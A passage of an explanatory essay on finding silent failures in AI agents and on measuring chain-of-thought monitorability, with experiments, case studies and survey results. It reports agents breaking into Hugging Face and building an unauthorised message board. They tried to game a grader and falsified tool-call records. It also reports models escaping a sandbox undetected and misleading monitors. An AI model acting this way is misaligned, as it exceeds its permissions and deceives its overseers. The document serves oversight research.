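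A guideline can be wrong even if many lessons support it. One such guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it took a first page of five items for the last and missed the rest, much as the invoice agent missed 140 rows. The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty, and the agent then completed the task.

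### Testing a single memory

The count of supporting lessons could not reveal this fault, because it measures how often a lesson recurs. To find out what one entry does, an experimenter has to withhold or edit it while holding everything else constant.

One method is to have the harness deliver the entry at random. *Delivered, Not Used* describes one such system, *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026), which delivers memories with known probabilities. Suppose the rule about counting rows is relevant to 400 of the invoice company's tasks, and the harness delivers it on a random half of them. If the agent succeeds on 132 of 200 tasks with the rule and 120 of 200 without it, the estimated effect of delivering the rule is 6 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 15, so even 400 tasks may be too few to judge one entry. The estimate also includes tasks on which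 the agent received the rule and ignored it.

If the harness delivered the rule more often on hard tasks, a simple comparison would make the rule look harmful. To correct for this, let *D* be 1 if the harness delivers the entry and 0 if not, let *Y* be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if not, and let *p* be the probability of delivery for that task. The estimated effect is the average over tasks of

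*DY* / *p* − (1 − *D*)*Y* / (1 − *p*).

This weighting counts a success more heavily when the task was less likely to be assigned to that condition. It works only if every task had some chance of being assigned to each condition. The experimenter should also freeze the memory store during the test, as Chen and colleagues did. Otherwise, withholding an entry from one task could change what the agent writes down for the next.

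An experimenter can also delete a memory entry and run the task again. This is quicker to set up but, like deleting a step from a trace, can miss an effect if the same information appears elsewhere. Deletion also shortens the input, which may itself improve results. *VibeMemBench* tested this on 62 cases in which a bulky record had accompanied worse results. Deleting lines that looked like stray instructions recovered an average of 0.60 successes out of four runs, while deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48. The length of the record therefore seems to have mattered more than the instructions. Since *VibeMemBench* selected cases with poor results, some of the recovery in both groups could be regression to the mean. Rerunning the cases with the record unchanged would show how much.

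Changing a memory entry's content keeps the length about the same. *Delivered, Not Used* describes *The Compliance Trap* (2026) as comparing pairs of runs with different memory contents to find where a memory first diverts the agent and whether the agent recovers.

The invoice company could restart day five several times each with the original note of €41,200, with a corrected note of €68,900, and with no note. Without a note, the agent would probably query the database again, receive the same 200 rows and record the same false credit. Deleting the note would then seem to make no difference, even though correcting it would have prevented the error.

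## Case reports from systems in use

The invoice company would think of rerunning day five with a corrected note only if it already suspected the note. Fault injection has a similar limit, because someone has to imagine a fault before injecting it. Case reports start with a failure that has already happened, so they can include faults nobody thought to test for. They can also record how a failure was discovered, which an experiment can't show.

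### A personal assistant in daily use

*When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal assistant that runs on one Mac and messages its user through WhatsApp and Discord. By June 2026 it had about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest. It also had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 checks that compared the system with its declared rules. Between 9 April and 2 June, its operator documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator stayed green.

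| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 | The messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then skipped its filter for five days |
| The system lost an error or its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
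| The system turned an error into false content | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone missed a setup step, or a diagnostic tool misled the operator | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The longest silent failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. The operator tested and rejected six other explanations over several weeks. The search took so long partly because macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. The operator finally found the cause in the operating system's log.

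At least two of the incidents involved memory. In one, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file it treated as scratch paper. The filename had a special meaning in the harness, so the harness began adding an instruction for the model to send a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The harness then removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. In the other, the harness saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change their Mac's security settings. Neither entry was false, so a recall test would not have found a fault in either.

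### From a malformed character to an invented crisis

One nightly job has a model extract interesting signals from about 290 notes, then has a model combine them into a digest. In one incident, it failed as follows:

1. Some text from the web contained a malformed character. The program crashed while writing a request to the model, and the harness rejected the incomplete request with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
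2. The job's logging function printed the error to the stream that the next program read as data.
3. That program saved the error messages as if they were signals from the notes.
4. The second model looked for a theme in them and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

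No test or check failed, so the digest was the only visible sign of the fault, and a reader could have discovered it only by doubting the story. The operator then investigated and traced the fault to the character.

The operator made several repairs, including cleaning up such characters. The most important was sending log messages to a separate stream, which would break the chain whatever caused the original error. Every repeated failure in the study followed a repair that addressed only the trigger of the first failure.

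### The operator's defences

The operator also began removing alerts from the chat history, labelling the sources of information given to models, and stopping the agent from writing to files with special meanings. Alerts about a failed component now travel by a route that does not depend on that component.

Another defence is to test each new check by deliberately breaking whatever it should protect. During one such test, the new check didn't fire. The harness had been looking for the code of 67 checks in the wrong place, so for months it had run none of them and recorded a pass each time.

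The operator reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again. The paper concludes that audits are good at preventing repeats but poor at predicting new failures. The first finding is weak evidence for this, because a failure that a check had caught would not have become a silent incident. The defences also caused failures. A tool that kept the scheduled jobs consistent with their official list led to three incidents.

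The study covers one system, which the study's only author designed and operates. Claude helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and nobody independent classified the incidents. The study is therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but the proportions in the table may not hold for other systems.

### Security flaws that pass the tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* studied coding agents on benchmark tasks instead of in a live system, but the agents made their own mistakes. Researchers gave seven coding-agent frameworks 150 Python tasks that called for secure code. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards. Among 1,030 usable traces, automated tools flagged 252 patches that passed the functional tests but might be insecure. Manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures.

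In 82 of these, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 its protection was incomplete. One task was to repair a program that built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

Four of the frameworks divide the work between agents with different roles, and an omission by one can pass through all the others. In one task, a program had to return any file the user named, but only if it was inside a safe folder. The planner listed reading the file and formatting the response as steps, but left out the restriction. The engineer followed the plan and added the user's text to the folder's path without checking that the resulting path stayed inside the folder. The reviewer checked that the program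 had all its functions, then approved it. The researchers traced the failure to the planner, but the plan contains no false statement, so a person could find the fault only by knowing what the plan should have included.

The four frameworks produced 115 of the failures. In 31 the planner omitted the security requirement, in 29 the flaw began as an omission in the architect's design, and in 27 the design introduced a new weakness. In all three groups, a reviewer also failed to stop the flaw.

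The 170 patches exclude those made secure when a reviewer caught a flaw and the engineer fixed it, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers miss flaws. A fair measure would also count the flaws that reviewers caught.

The cases are also far from independent. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same kind of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. The shared model may be one reason, although the frameworks also received similar prompts. If the shared model is a reason, a reviewer that runs on the same model as the engineer may add little protection.

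### Diagnosing the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could establish.

The evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The main model involved could not be questioned because OpenAI had deactivated it.

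The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and a broader search later produced most of the rest. To test the larger set, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked in it for the action that had sent each one. They found 93, which is consistent with a true rate of about 86 to 97 per cent.

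Agents had also falsified the record of some of their own tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts in the larger set. The investigators found only falsified calls that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A harness that keeps its records where agents can't reach them would make such an investigation more reliable.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read them. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

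The reasoning traces were most useful for establishing motive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, the program that would grade them, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Someone who saw only that agents had taken data from Hugging Face might have assumed that they wanted the answers to their test.

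Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer. One agent passed the belief to its successor, which then organised hundreds of others to work around a check that didn't exist. The message board, which served as a shared memory, spread this mistake much as the invoice agent's note carried its false total to day five.

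These traces deserve some trust. The agents wrote them while planning, and although they tried to falsify the record of their actions, they showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. But the investigators had no time to check the analyst's classifications in detail, and they found the two main motives hard to separate.

Conclusions based on what the traces leave out are weaker. Scans found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. Models often fail to mention things that influence them, so the agents may have wanted to hide even though such reasoning was scarce. Readers of the published report also have less evidence than the investigators did, because OpenAI allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning and the rest are paraphrases.

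It is still unclear why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The investigators think agents probably did not alter the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by then some agents had gained the access to do so. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation that included training could take weeks or months.

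### How the failures came to light

By a rough estimate, people reading the assistant's output caught 70 per cent of its silent failures. For example, the user noticed that a digest seemed shallow or an expected analysis had not arrived. The operator set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output without doing any coding, and the paper acknowledges that this operator may be unusually attentive.

Reading the output would have helped less with the coding agents, whose programs worked normally on harmless inputs. At OpenAI, agents were already misusing an internal software repository in June, and on 4 July their heavy traffic caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased the messages agents had left there. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents began exchanging messages again the next day. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

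| Cases | How the failures came to light | Failures likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Mostly a person reading the output | Plausible messages that the reader believed |
| Coding frameworks | Automated security checks, then manual review | Flaws that the automated checks did not recognise |
| OpenAI agents before the July tests | An outage | Misuse that disrupted nothing |

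How failures come to light affects any frequency calculated from them. Suppose *N*ᵢ failures of type *i* occur and each has a probability *d*ᵢ of discovery. The expected share of that type among the reported cases is roughly

*N*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *N*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all types. If an assistant fails to send 100 messages and sends 100 false ones, and its user notices 80 per cent of the missing messages but 20 per cent of the false ones, missing messages will make up 80 per cent of the reports. A reader of the reports would conclude that false messages were rare.

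The 70 per cent figure has a similar problem, because the study leaves out faults that the tests caught. Suppose people caught 15 of the 22 incidents, and the tests caught another 200 faults before they reached the user. People would then have caught only 15 of 222, or about 7 per cent. The 60-day maximum may also be too low, since any failure that was still silent in June is missing from the study.

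The 170 failures in 1,030 traces (16.5 per cent) are also not an estimate of how often coding agents fail silently, because the researchers chose some of the tasks to find more examples of rare failures and reviewed only the patches that their tools had flagged. Fault-injection studies can give a fabrication rate, because the experimenters know how many runs contained the fault.

To estimate how often its agent fails silently, the invoice company could choose finished accounts at random and redo them by hand. If it checked 100 and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The checker would also need a lookup that returned every row.

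## Surveys of how readable and how complete models' reasoning is

The investigators of the July incident could work out many agents' goals because the agents had planned in words that people and other models could follow. Surveys check how common such readable planning is by applying one measure to many models.

### Grading legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces from five models for legibility and coverage, each on a scale of 0 to 4.

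| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or in a different language from the question | None of the necessary steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others do not | Some steps, but several important ones are missing |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | Every necessary step |

A trace can do well on one score and badly on the other. A complete proof in Chinese in reply to an English question would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. If the trace were only a clear English sentence announcing a plan to solve the problem, it would score 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage.

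The researchers used only hard questions, because a model may answer an easy one without relying on its trace. They also graded only correct answers, since a model tends to write a confused trace when a question is too hard for it. This keeps a model's skill from directly distorting its scores, but it means each model is graded on a different set of questions, the kind of selection Pan and Pan warn about.

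To check the grader, the researchers took a good trace about balancing a chemical reaction, damaged it by hand to varying degrees, and revised the grader's instructions until its scores matched their own. They then damaged a larger set of real traces automatically, for example by encoding the text or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as expected. The second test is better evidence because they had not tuned the instructions on those traces, though it covers only the kinds of damage they thought of.

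| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The percentages are average scores divided by four, so a high percentage is compatible with a fair number of flawed traces. Qwen's 95.3 per cent for coverage could mean that 19 per cent of its traces each lost one point, or that 5 per cent lost all four. The grader found some serious gaps, including GPT-OSS solutions that never appeared in the trace.

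The researchers consider most differences between models negligible. Because every score is so close to the maximum, the measure is little help in choosing between two good designs, but a developer could use it to notice if their next model did much worse. The measure reflects how models write by default, and the researchers recommend separate tests for models that try to hide their reasoning.

### Whether a trace helps a weaker model

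A strong grader may bridge small gaps in a trace without noticing them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore tested whether much weaker models could make use of a trace. They collected 84,396 traces, one from each of 12 open models for each of 7,033 questions in mathematics, science and logic. The scoring works as follows:

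1. Keep only the questions that all 12 models answered correctly.
2. Cut each trace after every third sentence, and give a weak model everything up to the cut.
3. Let the weak model continue for up to 1,024 tokens, then make it answer.
4. Average the weak model's accuracy over all the points in the trace.

Suppose a weak model answers wrongly after reading 20 and 40 per cent of a trace, but correctly after 60, 80 and 100 per cent. The trace then scores 3/5, or 0.6. If it answered correctly only after reading the whole trace, the score would be 0.2.

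A trace that opened with the answer would score 1 without explaining anything. A second score therefore measures how evenly the useful information is spread. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces in which the weak model first succeeds in segment *x* of 50, the second score is

−Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) / log 50.

It is 1 if first successes are spread evenly across the 50 segments and 0 if they all fall in a single segment. In the table, 1 is the best rank in each column, and the shortest traces rank first for brevity.

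| Model | Accuracy | Help to weak models | Even spread | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
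| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for helping weaker ones. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 rank third and fourth for accuracy and first and third for help. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and help, while the overall ranks in its table give only about −0.17. With 12 models, either figure could easily be chance. Neither the most accurate models nor the least accurate ones seem to reliably produce the most helpful traces.

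Long traces generally helped more. OpenReasoning-32B, whose traces ranked second for help, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. But length does not fully explain the ranking, because the ranking adjusted for length still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. The two weak models produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90.

The two surveys suggest legibility depends on the reader, as it did in the experiments that trained models to convince a weaker checker. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7 per cent with Gemini as the grader but came second to last when weak models had to use its traces. Its traces may be clear but skip steps that a weak model can't supply. This matters to a company that wants a small, cheap model to check its agent's work. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that traces with high scores are easier for weak monitors to verify in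 maths and logic, but less so when the reasoning depends on facts.

### Solving problems without writing

A clear reasoning trace can still omit work that the model did without writing it down. Researchers measure how much a model could omit by making it answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, and finding the hardest problems it can still solve. They express difficulty as the time a person would need. The model's no-writing time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model that solved 80 per cent of 5-minute problems, 50 per cent of 20-minute problems and 20 per cent of 80-minute problems would have a horizon of 20 minutes.

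A longer horizon weakens the case for relying on traces, which rests partly on models having to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that the most severe harms would probably require sophisticated planning, which would appear in the trace. If a plan takes a person 20 minutes to work out, a model with a 6-minute horizon would probably have to write some of it down, but a model with a 40-minute horizon might not. It might write the plan down anyway, so the horizon indicates only how much could be missing from a trace.

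In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a large rise in the difficulty of maths problems that models could solve without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

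A separate test with a wider range of tasks supports this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved almost everything in the test, leaving few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Astra did much better than earlier models on puzzles and chains of look-ups, where each step depends on the one before and a model should most need to write out its reasoning.

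The researchers had not expected this so soon. Their median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. PulseAugur's *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, a summary of their earlier study, reports a horizon of just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and says that horizons had doubled every year. At that rate, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years.

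### Trends between generations

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report AISI's results from testing models before release. They conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Three weeks earlier, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of possible causes. It examined two indirect measures of monitorability: what a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can change the content of its trace when told to. A rise in either is a bad sign for monitoring.

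| Factor | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Better prediction improves problem-solving without writing |
| Architecture | Some changes improve problem-solving without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on text that models generated | Can increase control over the trace |

The study measures the quality of prediction by perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, perplexity is

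exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so if this finding holds, developers may struggle to improve pretraining without also making models more capable when they don't write out their reasoning.

In early 2026, most of the models OpenAI tested could alter their reasoning traces on instruction less than 10 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a rate of 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on traces of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

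It is unclear how reinforcement learning affects this ability. In the March tests, reinforcement learning reduced the ability in an open model by more than a factor of ten, but the November study found that it can also increase the ability. The effect may depend on what the training rewards or on the model being trained.

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past monitors in some of OpenAI's tests. AISI tested control only in models given explicit instructions, so its results do not measure how often models alter their traces in ordinary use.

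AISI also tested monitoring more directly by having models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for a newer, unnamed model. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it succeeded undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Comparing it fairly with the earlier models over all runs would require their refusal rates too. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos without its usual safeguards.

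Developers can limit the decline to some extent by using more computation. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

### Whether reading the trace still helps

Traces can still be worth reading after a decline from a high starting point. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested whether monitors could catch agents secretly doing a second task. Access to GPT-5's traces raised the share of cases caught by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its traces, or because monitors already caught it very often from its actions alone. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that reading traces worked better than watching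 actions alone, and rated most models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

Those results come from models older than Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful for newer ones, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

But a trace can also make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated runs where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full traces. Neither the reason nor the number of runs is known. The other model's justifications may have misled the reviewer, and because the two models are closely related, they may share blind spots.

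As a safeguard, the monitor could review each run twice, with and without the trace, and flag it if either review raises an alarm. This would miss at most 19 per cent of these runs but produce more false alarms.

### A proposal for disclosure

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini because the providers supply only summaries of the reasoning traces. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list five conditions they think monitoring depends on and propose that developers publish an indicator for each.

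| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The trace exists and complex reasoning requires it | Access for qualified outsiders to raw traces and details of the architecture |
| People can read the trace | Average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The trace reflects the computation | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
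| The trace adds to what actions reveal | The monitor's results with actions only, the trace only, and both |

They chose the five indicators from 21 candidates by rating each for qualities such as how informative it is and how easily an outsider could verify it. The ratings are their own judgement, although they consulted about ten researchers. They reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that no company reports all five indicators, though each is reported by at least one company. The companies use different tasks and definitions, so readers can't rank the models from the published figures.

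The legibility score may be the least informative of the five. Google DeepMind describes the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible but says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors, so a model could score near 4 even as monitoring becomes harder. None of the five scores measures how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, which rose sharply with Astra. Under this proposal, outsiders with access to the model would have to test that themselves.

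Davies and Bearman hope that, with disclosure, a developer's reputation would suffer if it let monitorability fall. They acknowledge that OpenAI reported a substantial fall with Astra and released the model anyway.

### Telling a design's effect from everything else

A survey can show that one model's traces are harder to follow than another's, but not why if the models differ in several ways. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining, measured by perplexity, barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Press reports suggest, though OpenAI has not confirmed, that Astra also has a new architecture that lets it do more reasoning between words. Either change could have lengthened Astra's no-writing horizon, and comparing released models can't show how much each contributed.

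The ranking of the 12 open models raises a similar problem. Three families appear in two sizes, and in each family the two sizes rank within two places of each other for how much they help weak models. Family therefore seems to matter more than size, but the cause could be shared training data, rewards or architecture.

The invoice company would face the same difficulty if it installed its new harness in the week its provider released a new model. Suppose reviewers could find the decisive step in 60 per cent of failed runs with the old model and old harness, 45 per cent with the new model and old harness, and 55 per cent with the new model and new harness. The new model would have lowered the rate by 15 points and the new harness would have raised it by 10, but the harness would look harmful if the company compared only the first and last figures. To separate the two effects, the company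 would have to test the new model with the old harness, even though it never meant to use that combination.

Test conditions can also affect what models write. Exame reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real coding work. A survey based on such tests may therefore describe traces unlike those the same models write for customers.

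An experiment that changes only the training avoids much of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards a model when its trace makes its output easier to predict. This improved monitorability in all three models whose traces earlier training had made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded. Since each model is compared with its own earlier version, a new architecture or better pretraining cannot explain the gains. The reward could still encourage a model to state its conclusion more plainly without disclosing what led to it, so it would be useful to also test whether traces disclose a planted influence.
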